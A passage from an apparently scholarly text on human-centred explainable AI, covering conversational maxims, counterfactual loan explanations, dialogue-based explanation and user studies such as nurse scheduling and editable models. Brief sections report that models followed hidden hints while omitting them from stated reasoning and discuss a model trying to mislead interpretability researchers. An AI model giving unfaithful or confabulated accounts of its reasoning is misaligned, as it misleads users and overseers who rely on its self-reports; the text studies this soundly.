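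| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

Participants used the probabilities, since fewer of them chose the single disease as it became less likely. But those who read totals behaved as if the simple explanation had started out about four times as probable as the complex one. For example, when the single disease was half as probable as the complex explanation, multiplying its odds by four would make it twice as probable, which is a 67 per cent chance, and 67 per cent of participants chose it.

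The choice also seems to have affected how people remembered the evidence. At odds of 1 to 2, participants in the third experiment who had chosen the single disease estimated on average that 19 per cent of aliens had it. Those who had chosen the pair estimated 8 per cent, close to the true figure of about 7 per cent.

In the last experiment, Lombrozo told some participants how many aliens had both of the other diseases, so they did not have to work it out. When the odds were 2 to 3 against the single disease, only 17 per cent of these participants chose it, compared with 61 per cent in the second experiment. Asking other participants for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one made less difference, with 46 per cent choosing the single disease.

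Miller's phrase is too strong. Lombrozo's participants relied on simplicity mainly when they would have had to combine probabilities themselves, and most followed the probabilities when she gave them the combined figures. The participants were also students at one elite university, reasoning about invented diseases.

Later research suggests that the preference for simple explanations depends on the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that 544 adults favoured simplicity most when, as in the Zorg study, they chose between one cause and two causes for two independent effects. The preference was modest when two causes had to combine to produce one effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement of causes. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) adds that simple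 explanations often fit the data less well. A developer who reduces an explanation to one cause because people like simplicity may encourage a mistake that a clearly stated probability would have prevented.

### The rules of conversation

The philosopher Paul Grice described four maxims that people follow when they cooperate in a conversation:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
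- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hilton argued in 1990 that explanations follow the same maxims, so a good explanation has to be more than true. Explanations in explainable AI can break them in several ways. Telling the refused applicant that her debt is 40 per cent of her income breaks the maxim of quality when the lender calculated no such ratio. Mentioning her low income when she has asked about a neighbour who earns the same breaks the maxim of relation. MYCIN's first explanations broke the maxim of manner for physicians because they were in LISP code. Miller thinks that the maxims also apply to visual explanations, since a good picture also shows only what is relevant to the question.

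In *Attribution in conversational context*, Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people fit explanations to what a listener knows. Participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a person who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They tended to pick an unusual factor that they thought the listener didn't know about. Participants who readily adjusted their behaviour to the people around them did this no more than others, and if anything less. Fitting an explanation to the listener therefore doesn't seem to require unusual social skill.

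Breaking the maxims of quantity and relation by adding irrelevant facts can weaken the effect of the relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student named David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the description also included irrelevant facts, people predicted better grades for the David who studied 3 hours and worse grades for the one who studied 31. The effect disappeared in a later study in which participants were told that the facts had been picked at random from David's history, which suggests that people normally assume a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. An attribution chart that lists 30 features, most of them with tiny contributions, may similarly weaken the effect of the two that matter.

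### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Counterfactual explanations put several of these findings into practice. They describe a change to the input that would have produced a different outcome, such as "if your debt had been 10, the lender would have approved you". In Miller's terms, the approval is the foil, and the lower debt is a counterfactual, an alternative to something that caused the refusal. The explanation is short, identifies something the applicant may be able to change, and doesn't require her to understand the model.

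*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes choosing the counterfactual that changes the input as little as possible, or in a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world". For the loan, the rule is

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 5

where x is the real application, x′ is an altered one, f gives the score and d measures the distance between the two applications.

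The applicant needs 2 more points. She could get them by reducing her debt from 12 to 10 (15 − 10 = 5) or by increasing her income from 30 to 34 (17 − 12 = 5). Measured in thousands, the change in debt is smaller, because each thousand of debt moves the score twice as far as each thousand of income. The attribution ranked income first because it compared her with the average applicant, whereas the counterfactual measures how far a figure has to move to reach the cut-off.

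But the answer changes when the distance is measured differently.

| Measure of distance | Nearest application that passes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Total change, in thousands | Income 30, debt 10 | 2 |
| Straight-line distance, in thousands | Income 30.8, debt 10.4 | 1.79 |
| Largest single change, in thousands | Income 31.33, debt 10.67 | 1.33 |
| Total change, as a percentage of her present figures | Income 34, debt 12 | 13.3% |
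| Number of figures changed | Income 30, debt 10, or income 34, debt 12 | 1 |

The fourth row reverses the first, because 2 is almost 17 per cent of her debt but 4 is only 13 per cent of her income. None of the answers is wrong, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one measure. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features rarely have directly comparable scales. A developer can put them on a common scale by dividing each change by the feature's range or spread, but then the advice to one applicant depends on how much other applicants differ. *GeCo* (2021) describes a system that combines the number of features changed, the total change and the largest single change, but somebody still has to decide how to weight them.

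The applicant may also be unable to make the nearest change. She might have no savings to pay off 2,000 of debt, but be able to take a better-paid job. If she has to borrow 3,000 to buy a car for the job, her debt rises to 15 and she needs an income of 40 to pass, not 34. GeCo therefore looks for the nearest change that satisfies a set of constraints, which could rule out impossible changes such as becoming younger. The 2017 proposal suggests considering changes in income together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation. It also recommends giving people several counterfactuals instead of only the best one. This makes sense to me because the applicant knows better than the lender what she can change, although a long list would break the maxim of quantity.

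A counterfactual can also be true but hide something important. Suppose the lender's model also subtracted 4 points for the applicant's postcode. Her score would be −1, and she would pass with a debt of 6. Telling her this would be accurate and might be useful, but it wouldn't reveal that the lender had penalised her for where she lives. *The Hidden Assumptions* notes that counterfactuals are used partly to satisfy European data protection law, which, on the official interpretation, requires at least an explanation of specific decisions. An explanation that only tells people how to pass next time does little to help them contest the decision.

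### Building an explanation together

A counterfactual is still a message from the system to the applicant. In *Explanation as a social practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) object to treating an accurate description of a system's inner workings as a complete explanation, because this takes little account of the person receiving it. They also think adapting explanations to people's preferences isn't enough if those people remain passive.

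In this account, the two parties construct the explanation together, a process called co-construction. The explainer monitors the other person for signs of understanding or confusion and provides scaffolding, which is temporary help suited to what the person can manage so far. The other person provides those signs, for example by asking a question or repeating a point incorrectly. The parties' wider social roles, such as doctor and patient, affect what each expects of the other.

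In the loan example, the applicant can contribute information that the system lacks. Suppose the system tells her that her debt of 12 is 2 too high, and she replies that she paid off 3 last month. If she is right, her debt is 9, her score is 6 and the lender should approve the loan. The system's explanation described the model's calculation correctly, but only the applicant could point out that one of the inputs was out of date.

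Researchers built systems for explanatory dialogue long before language models. According to Miller, Alison Cawsey's EDGE tracked what the user knew and their level of expertise, planned its explanation one step at a time, and allowed interruptions. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed that the explainer end such a dialogue by testing the other person with new questions, since people can think they understand when they don't. For instance, the lender's system could ask the applicant whether she would pass with an income of 31 and a debt of 11. Someone who had understood the formula would say no, because 15.5 − 11 is only 4.5.

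### Language models that keep track of the user

Language models make this kind of conversation much easier to build. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should help people understand it the way a good teacher would. Over many turns, the language model would form a mental model of the user, including what they know and misunderstand, and use this to decide what to explain next. It would also take the initiative, for example by clarifying something before the user asks. The user would in turn form a better mental model of the language model.

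The model's picture of the user could be implicit, as when it takes account of an earlier remark that the user knows nothing about gravitational waves, or explicit, such as an organised record of what the user has understood. Kim and colleagues argue that without one, the model would have to guess what the user needs or explain everything at length.

One proposed example builds on work in which grandmasters learned AlphaZero's chess concepts from puzzles, without any discussion. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then choose puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. In another example, researchers would question a model while altering its internal states, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A model trying to mislead the researchers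 would have to give answers consistent with the internal states they could observe.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Conversations are hard to reproduce or compare, because each user's replies become part of the method. They don't automatically produce a document that other people can check, although the model could write a summary at the end. The model's understanding of a user may also change its behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways. Most importantly, the proposal assumes a cooperative model. They think methods that examine the model's internals directly may be more suitable for detecting deception in high-stakes settings.

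In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that the conversation is part of the explanation, including its timing, its tone and how the system responds to confusion. In one of their scenarios, a student named Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation of the arithmetic, which doesn't help because she is misreading which term to isolate. A human tutor would probably have noticed the pattern and asked her what she thought was going wrong.

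The evidence that such dialogue helps is mostly indirect. Slugoski and colleagues found that people fit explanations to their listeners, but this doesn't show that the listeners understood more as a result. The cases that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed are more direct evidence, because they included misunderstandings that only dialogue could correct. Cawsey tried EDGE on a small number of people, without a formal comparison. Kim and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, and Mathur and Desai's scenarios are composites adapted from earlier studies. This work gives good reasons to test dialogue, but it doesn't show how much dialogue improves understanding or for whom.

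### Fluent answers and the maxim of quality

Another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios shows how conversation could make explanations worse. David tells a travel assistant that he likes the outdoors, has a limited budget and is travelling with a child. When he asks about its recommendation, the assistant says it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because he likes the outdoors and is travelling with a child. The answer is relevant, brief and clear, and it refers to things David said. But he can't tell whether those things affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reasons together afterwards.

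The assistant may therefore have followed three of Grice's maxims but broken the maxim of quality. Grice's version of that maxim also rules out claims made without enough evidence, so the assistant could break it even if its answer were true.

Bertram Malle and colleagues found that speakers add phrases such as "she thinks" when they want to distance themselves from a claim. "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker also believes the key is there, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" does not. A language model that states its reasons without such a phrase sounds as if it knows them.

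Listeners also take the source into account. Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident that contained false assumptions. When the account came from a neutral bystander, people later remembered the assumptions as facts, even if they had seen the correct facts themselves. They didn't do this when the account came from one of the drivers. If users think of an AI system as a neutral bystander, they may accept its statements about itself just as readily.

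Research from 2025 and 2026 gives reason for caution about models' explanations of themselves. In some tests, researchers put a hint about the answer into a question, and models often followed the hint but left it out of their written reasoning. But Gemma could usually describe the effect of the new words that Hewitt and colleagues trained. Models can evidently report some things about themselves correctly, but a user can't tell from the wording which reports are correct.

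Researchers can check a model's account by changing its internal states, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "spider", and seeing whether the answer changes. Most users can't look inside a model, but they can sometimes test a stated reason from outside. In the loan example, anyone who can submit applications can check the claim that a debt of 10 would have been enough.

David could likewise repeat his request without mentioning the child. If the assistant still recommended the park, the child might still have mattered the first time, because his love of the outdoors might have been enough to produce the same recommendation. He would have to remove each reason separately, then both together, and repeat each version several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same request.

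## Designing explanations with users, in repeated rounds

Few users will repeat a request several times to check an assistant's reasons, as David would have to. Designers can spare them some of this work by finding out what users need to know while the system is still easy to change. In user-centred design, designers study users, build a prototype, test it with users and revise it, usually more than once.

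ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, describes a cycle of four activities. Designers study the context of use, which includes who the users are, what they want to do and the conditions they work in. They then specify what those users need, produce a design, and evaluate it against those needs. If the evaluation reveals a problem, they return to whichever activity caused it. For example, a lender's designers might learn in interviews that refused applicants want to know what to change, and draft a letter telling them they would have been approved with a debt of 10. If applicants read this as a promise of approval next year, the designers need to revise the wording. If applicants ignore the letter because they dispute the debt figure, the designers misunderstood what applicants needed.

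A single user test at the end of development can show that an explanation fails, but by then the developers have already chosen the technique, and changing it takes a lot of work.

Participatory design gives users and other affected people a share in the decisions. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when researchers worked with trade unions on workplace computers. Applicants would help to decide what the lender's system explains, and perhaps whether the lender should use it at all, whereas in user-centred design the lender can listen to them and then decide alone.

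### Interviews and question lists

Designers can use interviews and observation to learn what people want to know and at what point in their work. In 2019 Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted the reasons for each prediction, but they also needed an introduction to the model before the first case, including its known strengths and weaknesses and what its developers had designed it to do well, much as they would get to know a colleague before relying on a second opinion. A saliency map can't provide this information because it covers only one image.

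People often struggle to say what they want from a system they have never used, and a list of questions gives them something to react to. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, created a question bank that represents users' needs as questions they might ask about an AI system. They used it in interviews with 20 user-experience and design practitioners who worked on AI products, to find gaps between existing algorithms and what the products needed. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, built a design process around such questions. Users' questions determine which technique the designers choose and how they evaluate the result, and a guide matches types of question to techniques. The researchers demonstrated the process on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

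For the refused loan, a small guide of this kind might look like this:

| Applicant's question | Suitable technique | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why was my score so low? | Feature attribution | Compared with the average applicant, income cost 5 points and debt cost 2 |
| What would have been enough? | Counterfactual | A debt of 10 |
| How does the lender decide in general? | The model itself | 0.5 × income − debt, with a cut-off of 5 |
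| Is my debt figure correct? | None | Someone has to check the records |

The question in the last row may be the one that matters most to the applicant, but no algorithm for explaining models can answer it. This is why designers should collect questions before they choose techniques. The 2020 question bank is weak here because it started from existing algorithms and its interviewees were designers, who could report users' needs only second-hand.

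### Prototypes and thinking aloud

Once designers know roughly what users need, they can test a design before writing any software. They can use a paper prototype, which is a set of drawings that a researcher swaps as the participant makes choices. In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they work, so designers learn how participants interpret each part of an explanation as well as whether they reach the right answer.

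A team at Oregon State University ran several such rounds with game-playing AI agents. The team wanted users to be able to say when they would let an agent play for them. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes a first experiment in which 124 people followed 14 decisions by an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group that saw neither, and people in all four groups were erratic at predicting its moves.

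The team suspected that the agent was part of the problem, because it had no model of what would happen next. They built a new agent that searched through possible futures in a game based on StarCraft 2. They gave 11 students explanations that showed this search and another 11 students explanations that didn't. The students who saw the search made 48 statements that drew on the explanations, while the others made 20. But the students also had to work out for themselves how to assess an agent, which took much of their effort.

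The next design therefore added a procedure called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). The team adapted it from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. A facilitator explains the game and the agent's objective. For each decision, the user says what should happen, watches what happens, explains why it happened, and notes what they learned. At the end, they draw lessons from the decisions as a whole.

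The first version used pre-drawn pictures of explanations instead of working software. Eleven participants, one at a time, thought aloud over the pictures and wrote answers to questions on index cards after every third decision. The researchers later built the questions into the computer interface. Each question prompted a different kind of thinking. When asked what should happen next, participants mostly talked about what the agent could do (71 of 122 remarks). When asked what they would change, they most often talked about how to achieve a result (56 of 114). Of all 750 remarks, only 5 were about why the agent had not done something. Miller's survey suggests that people often wonder about this, but none of the questions on the cards were about it.

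In a final comparison, people looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning using the same explanations, with or without the procedure. Those who used the procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for those who didn't. They also found significantly more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports was correct. The researchers didn't test the questions separately, so the benefit might come from making a prediction first, writing things down, or having to look longer.

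In a co-design workshop, users help produce the design instead of only reacting to it. Danding Wang and colleagues used one in 2019 to combine users' knowledge with theory. They first drew up a framework that links how people reason, and the errors they tend to make, to types of explanation. For example, a doctor may overestimate the likelihood of a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, so an explanation could show how common the disease is. They applied the framework to a diagnostic tool for intensive care and then worked through the design with clinicians, who could say whether a remedy for such errors would fit their work.

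### From a ward's needs to a scheduling tool

Nurse scheduling is a good example because the users are experts, the explanations are simple and the results were partly disappointing. In many hospitals, ward managers assign nurses to early, late and night shifts by hand, four to ten weeks ahead. They must satisfy working-time rules and staff wishes without knowing how many patients will need care or how many nurses will be ill. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe designing a tool for this job on the principles of ISO 9241-210 and testing it in a German hospital.

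In earlier focus groups with 21 nurses and supervisors, most expected AI scheduling to be more efficient and fairer, but 38 per cent worried about its reliability and the loss of human oversight. Rollwagen and colleagues therefore built a tool that suggests changes to an existing plan and lets the planner accept or decline each change. After a co-design session with an experienced shift planner, they grouped the model's hourly forecasts for the next 30 days into three eight-hour shifts a day, because people work in shifts. The tool also converts minutes of care into the number of nurses needed, at 480 minutes per nurse, so a forecast of 3,840 minutes becomes eight nurses.

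The prototype had two kinds of explanation. A shaded band around each forecast showed its uncertainty, and a note explained that a wider band meant less certainty. Each suggested change came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The program that produced the suggestions gave every schedule a penalty for wrong staffing levels and broken rules, then looked for single changes that lowered it. The reason shown was the part of the penalty that the change lowered most, so it came from the calculation but could be incomplete. For example, if moving a nurse to a day off removed 3 points for overstaffing and 1 for a broken rule, the planner saw only overstaffing.

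Sixteen hospital staff (twelve ward managers or their assistants, and four nurses) tried the tool while thinking aloud and wearing eye-tracking glasses. They answered questions about three versions of the forecast. The table gives their average F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the days they named that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct days that they named). A perfect score is 1.

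| What participants had to find | Forecast only | With uncertainty band | With band and past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that needed action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Most staff absences | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Least certain forecast of absences | | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Most certain forecast of care demand | | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Participants read the forecasts fairly well but the uncertainty badly. The think-aloud recordings showed that many looked at how high or low the band reached instead of how wide it was. Suppose the tool forecasts 11 nurses for Tuesday, with a range of 10 to 12, and 7 for Wednesday, with a range of 4 to 10. Wednesday is far less certain, but these participants would have picked Tuesday as the less certain day because its band reaches higher. The note didn't correct this mistake. Scores alone would have shown that the band failed,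 but not what to change.

Even people who understood the band didn't always know what to do about it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Average confidence in decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale when the band appeared. People should be less confident in an uncertain forecast, so the drop isn't necessarily a fault. But confidence had no significant relation to how well participants did, so the drop doesn't look like better judgement. Confidence rose to 4.44 in the version that showed past accuracy, but everyone saw that version last, so practice may explain part of the rise.

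The reasons for suggested changes were more popular. Eleven participants called them useful, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 of six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. With reasons, they spent a larger share of their looking time on the advice (a median of 23.7 per cent, up from 18.8) and a smaller share on the schedule itself (63.5 per cent, down from 71.2). Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. They may be right, but extra text will always attract some extra looking. The study also didn't establish which suggestions should have been accepted, so it can't show whether people relied on the advice appropriately.

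The researchers drew eight proposals from these results. They suggest replacing the band with coloured risk levels or written warnings, showing worked examples, and stating what a planner might do about an uncertain day. They also suggest giving shorter reasons within the schedule, with details on request, and explaining the forecasts too. The last three proposals are to encourage checking rather than maximum trust, make the AI easy to override, and include staff wishes and fairness in the calculation. These are plans for another round, and nobody has yet shown that they fix the problems.

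The participants' last proposal, that the schedule should take account of individual wishes, goes beyond explanation. Rewording "reduction of overstaffing" will not satisfy a nurse whose wishes the program never considered. One participant also raised the possibility that managers could use efficient schedules to justify cutting staff. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that responsible deployment requires participatory design that includes nurses as well as planners. Their own study, which included four nurses as testers, fell short of that.

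### Starting from what users already believe

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) starts with users' mental models of how to spot a fake product review, whereas the scheduling team started with a task and asked what would help people do it. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people, who thought aloud while judging real and fake reviews. The participants trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They distrusted long descriptions, contradictions, repeated urging to buy and professional-looking photographs.

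The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0. It had to classify a review as real or fake, give at least two or three cues, and explain how a person would interpret each cue and how each affected the verdict. The researchers used a second set of instructions to turn this output into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for a shopper. In one example, the explanation included the fact that the reviewer had described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

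The researchers then showed 166 online shoppers six reviews, each with one of these explanations and a version of the review with important words highlighted. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), the average ratings were 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for helping with decisions. People gave almost the same answers about satisfaction and understandability, so these scores probably reflect one overall impression more than separate qualities.

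The shoppers clearly preferred the written explanations, but the study doesn't show that the interviews caused this. Showing that would require comparing them with explanations ChatGPT wrote without the interviewees' cues. The highlighted words also came from a different classifier. ChatGPT had classified all the test reviews correctly, so the shoppers never saw a convincing explanation of a wrong answer, which is when persuasion does harm.

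Starting from users' beliefs also risks repeating their mistakes. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished until the study showed otherwise, and admitted that plain English had fooled them. The instructions nevertheless offered simple language and excessive detail as cues. An explanation built on a familiar but unreliable cue will be easy to understand and will strengthen the wrong mental model. The interviews were a good way to learn what people notice, but someone still had to check which of those cues distinguish fake reviews from real ones.

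### Letting users correct the model

In the designs described so far, users influence explanations mainly through the designers. Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2015) gave users a more direct role with explanatory debugging, in which the system explains a prediction and the user explains a correction back to it, and built a prototype called EluciDebug. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) lists their principles for explanations, which should support learning over repeated use, describe the model without oversimplifying it, include everything important, and avoid overwhelming the user. The last two principles conflict, so designers have to balance them.

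EluciDebug showed users how two things contributed to a prediction: how common each category was to begin with, and how strongly the words in the text pointed to it. Users could see every word the system used and add or remove words. Suppose a similar program sorts messages into "work" and "family", and 60 of the 100 messages so far were about work. The odds of work start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A new message contains "holiday", which is four times as common in family messages, and "budget", which is twice as common in work messages:

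odds of work = 1.5 × ¼ × 2 = 0.75

This is a probability of about 43 per cent, so the program files the message under "family". The user sees that "holiday" led to this choice and knows that her office uses the word for annual leave. When she removes it, the odds become 1.5 × 2 = 3, a probability of 75 per cent, and the message moves to "work". The program also stops counting "holiday" as evidence for "family" in other messages.

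She may also have introduced a new fault, if her relatives write about holidays too. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), Kulesza and colleagues therefore wanted users to be able to see the effect of a change immediately and reverse it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) adds that users can learn from watching how the model changes, and often need only a practical idea of how it behaves, not a deep understanding of its structure.

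This works well because the words in the explanation are the parts of the model. With an opaque model, the user corrects a simplified copy, and the developer has to find a way to apply the correction to the original. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) identified this step as a problem for interactive explanation.

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers a solution for small neural networks, based on a study of users. The researchers gave 14 students a basic tool for writing decision rules about incomes, house prices and heart disease, and asked them to think aloud. Most preferred rules that made sense to them, even when a supplied rule was more accurate. But the students struggled to choose cut-offs, such as the blood pressure at which risk rises, and to see which parts of a rule needed improving. The researchers concluded that a tool should present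 explanations in a form people can edit, accept rules in users' own terms, offer automatic improvements, and limit how far those improvements depart from what the user wrote.

Their tool, CoExplain, shows a neural network's decisions as a decision tree and turns the user's edited tree back into a network. Suppose a user writes that an applicant passes if income is at least 35 and debt is at most 12. One unit in the network stands for each test and gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. The next layer combines the results p and q by calculating

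max(0, p + q − 1)

which is 1 if both tests succeed and 0 if either fails. CoExplain replaces the sharp switch from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that training can move the cut-offs gradually. The network therefore only approximates the written rule for applicants very close to a cut-off. If the user asks for improvements, training reduces errors on the data and also penalises departures from the user's predictions and from the shape of the user's tree. Two sliders set the strength of these penalties.

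Forty-three students tested three versions. To create a disagreement, the researchers split each dataset in two, trained the original model on one part and gave participants a guideline rule from the other part.

| Version | Accuracy on the original model's data | Accuracy on the guideline's data | Average editing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% | |
| Editing alone | 59.8% | 71.4% | 7.18 minutes |
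| Editing with CoExplain | 69.9% | 75.7% | 3.36 minutes |

Editing made the model better on one set of cases and worse on the other. Whether a user's edits improve the model depends on which set is more like the cases it will be used on, and the researchers settled that in advance by supplying the guideline. In real use, a confident user with a mistaken rule could damage the model just as much and feel just as satisfied. The automatic improvements offer some protection, although participants accepted about 90 per cent of them, and one decided that he should perhaps just follow the AI.

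People who could edit were also much better at predicting the model's answers. For house prices, they were right almost 90 per cent of the time with the explanation in view, compared with 62 per cent for those who could only read it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active learning, since people remember what they produce themselves. But the editors were predicting a model that followed their own rules. As one said, "I know the rule well because I created it." They understood the edited model, but they may have learned little about the original.

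### Small samples and single settings

Ten interviews, 11 think-aloud sessions and 16 hospital staff are small samples to computer scientists, who are accustomed to test sets of thousands. Rollwagen and colleagues say that shift planners are hard to recruit and that they preferred real hospital staff to a larger sample, though they also call for bigger studies at several hospitals.

HCI researchers have a more general reply, which is that a design study mainly looks for faults. If a fault affects a share p of users, and n people try the design independently, the chance of seeing it at least once is

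1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects one user in five has a 91 per cent chance of turning up among 11 people and a 97 per cent chance among 16. If planners keep mistaking a band's height for its width, the designers can tell that the chart needs work without testing many more people. Small groups are less reliable for finding rare faults. A fault that affects one user in 50 has only a 28 per cent chance of turning up among 16 people, and in a hospital it may be the most important one to find. A study of 16 people also can't show that reasons have no effect on acceptance, only that a large effect is unlikely.

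The formula also assumes that the participants resemble the eventual users. All ten people in the fake-review interviews had a university degree, and seven had a background in computing or HCI. Miller and colleagues complained that AI researchers build explanations for themselves, and interviewing people with similar backgrounds doesn't entirely solve that problem. Naveed and colleagues argue that the sample was good enough because 166 shoppers later liked the explanations. This is weak support without a comparison to explanations designed without the interview findings.

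A design can also fit one setting too closely. The scheduling tool measures care by a German staffing rule, which one participant said hadn't applied on their intensive-care unit. The prototype's invented data didn't always match the size of participants' wards. HCI researchers would answer that the method is meant to be reused in other settings, not the finished screen. After-action review supports them, since medicine, transport and fire-fighting had all adapted it before anyone used it on AI. Findings from one setting are hypotheses to test in others, for example that other planners may misread bands too.

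### Requests that the model cannot meet

Nine people in the scheduling study wanted explanations of the forecasts, and one wondered why the tool could predict absences precisely on some days and not on others. The prototype contained no real reason for the difference, because the researchers had drawn the uncertainty bands by hand to suit the test questions. A finished tool would calculate the bands, but its forecasting network still might not contain a reason that a planner would recognise, such as a wave of flu. A language model could easily give such a reason even if the forecast wasn't based on it.

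Naveed and colleagues accept this risk more openly than most. They designed their explanations to follow users' reasoning, not the classifier's, and didn't test faithfulness. They argue that a faithful explanation gives a false sense of openness if nobody understands it, and that an intelligible one may have little to do with what the model did. They therefore propose "double accountability", which means that an explanation should let people check both how the system decided and whether the evidence in front of them supports the decision. The contradiction about the two presents passes the second check because any shopper can find it in the review. Their study doesn't show whether it influenced ChatGPT's verdict.

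Designers can make faithfulness a requirement in the cycle by testing each proposed explanation against the model before showing it to users. If an explanation fails, they can drop it or tell users that the system can't provide that information. Identifying a need through user research doesn't oblige anyone to invent an answer. Sometimes changing the model is better. Oregon State's team did this when they replaced an agent that couldn't look ahead, and CoExplain's users do it on a small scale whenever they rewrite a rule. Testing explanations and changing the model both require developers to be involved throughout, which adds to their work.

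### Models that change between rounds

Naveed and colleagues interviewed their participants in August 2025 and published in 2026. A supplier can replace a language model in that time, and the new model may generate different explanations when given instructions tuned to the old one. Users' mental models also go out of date, because someone who has learned when to distrust one version may be wrong about when to distrust the next.

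The best HCI reply is that people's questions change more slowly than models do. A refused loan applicant will want to know what would have been enough for approval whichever model the lender uses, and a hospital ward manager will still plan in shifts. Designers can therefore keep using a question bank, a list of observed misreadings and a set of test tasks when the model changes. Researchers at Oregon State, for example, kept studying when to rely on an agent while they changed the agent, the game and the explanations.

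This reply works less well when a new model changes the job. If a scheduling system began to write complete plans, managers would stop asking why it suggested moving one nurse and start asking what trade-offs it had made across the month. The old interviews wouldn't cover that. Designers can rerun the old test tasks whenever the model changes, which is fairly easy, and go back to observing users when the work changes. A team that has kept its index cards can at least start the next round quickly.

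## Testing whether an explanation produced understanding

The planners in the nurse-scheduling study called the reasons for suggested changes useful, but they accepted almost as many suggestions when they saw no reasons. Whether the reasons worked depends on their purpose. Studies of explanations measure at least four outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

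### Four outcomes

Suppose a loan officer sees the scoring model's recommendation on each application, together with an explanation, and then makes the final decision. A researcher could measure:

- Satisfaction: whether the officer likes the explanation and finds it helpful.
- Felt understanding: whether she believes she knows how the model reaches its recommendations.
- An accurate mental model: whether she can predict what the model will do, for example that it will refuse someone with an income of 30 and a debt of 11, because 15 − 11 is only 4.
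- Appropriate reliance: whether she follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

Researchers can use a questionnaire to measure how satisfied users are with an explanation and how well they feel they understand the system. To measure how accurate users' mental models are, or how much they rely on the system, researchers need a task with right and wrong answers. Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system, but more trust isn't necessarily better, because a user who trusts it completely will follow its wrong advice too. Following wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance.

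*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, cites a similar scheme that separates the quality of an explanation, satisfaction with it, the user's mental model and the user's performance. An earlier review, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), shows why the separation matters. It compared 97 user studies and found that explanations improved people's ratings of their own understanding but had mixed effects on their understanding when researchers tested it.

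### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists had a reason to expect this gap. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a 7-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
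2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question about each mechanism, such as how to pick a cylindrical lock, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants' first ratings were fairly high. The ratings fell after participants tried to write an explanation, and fell further after the test question. After reading the expert's account, participants judged that their original understanding had been shallow.

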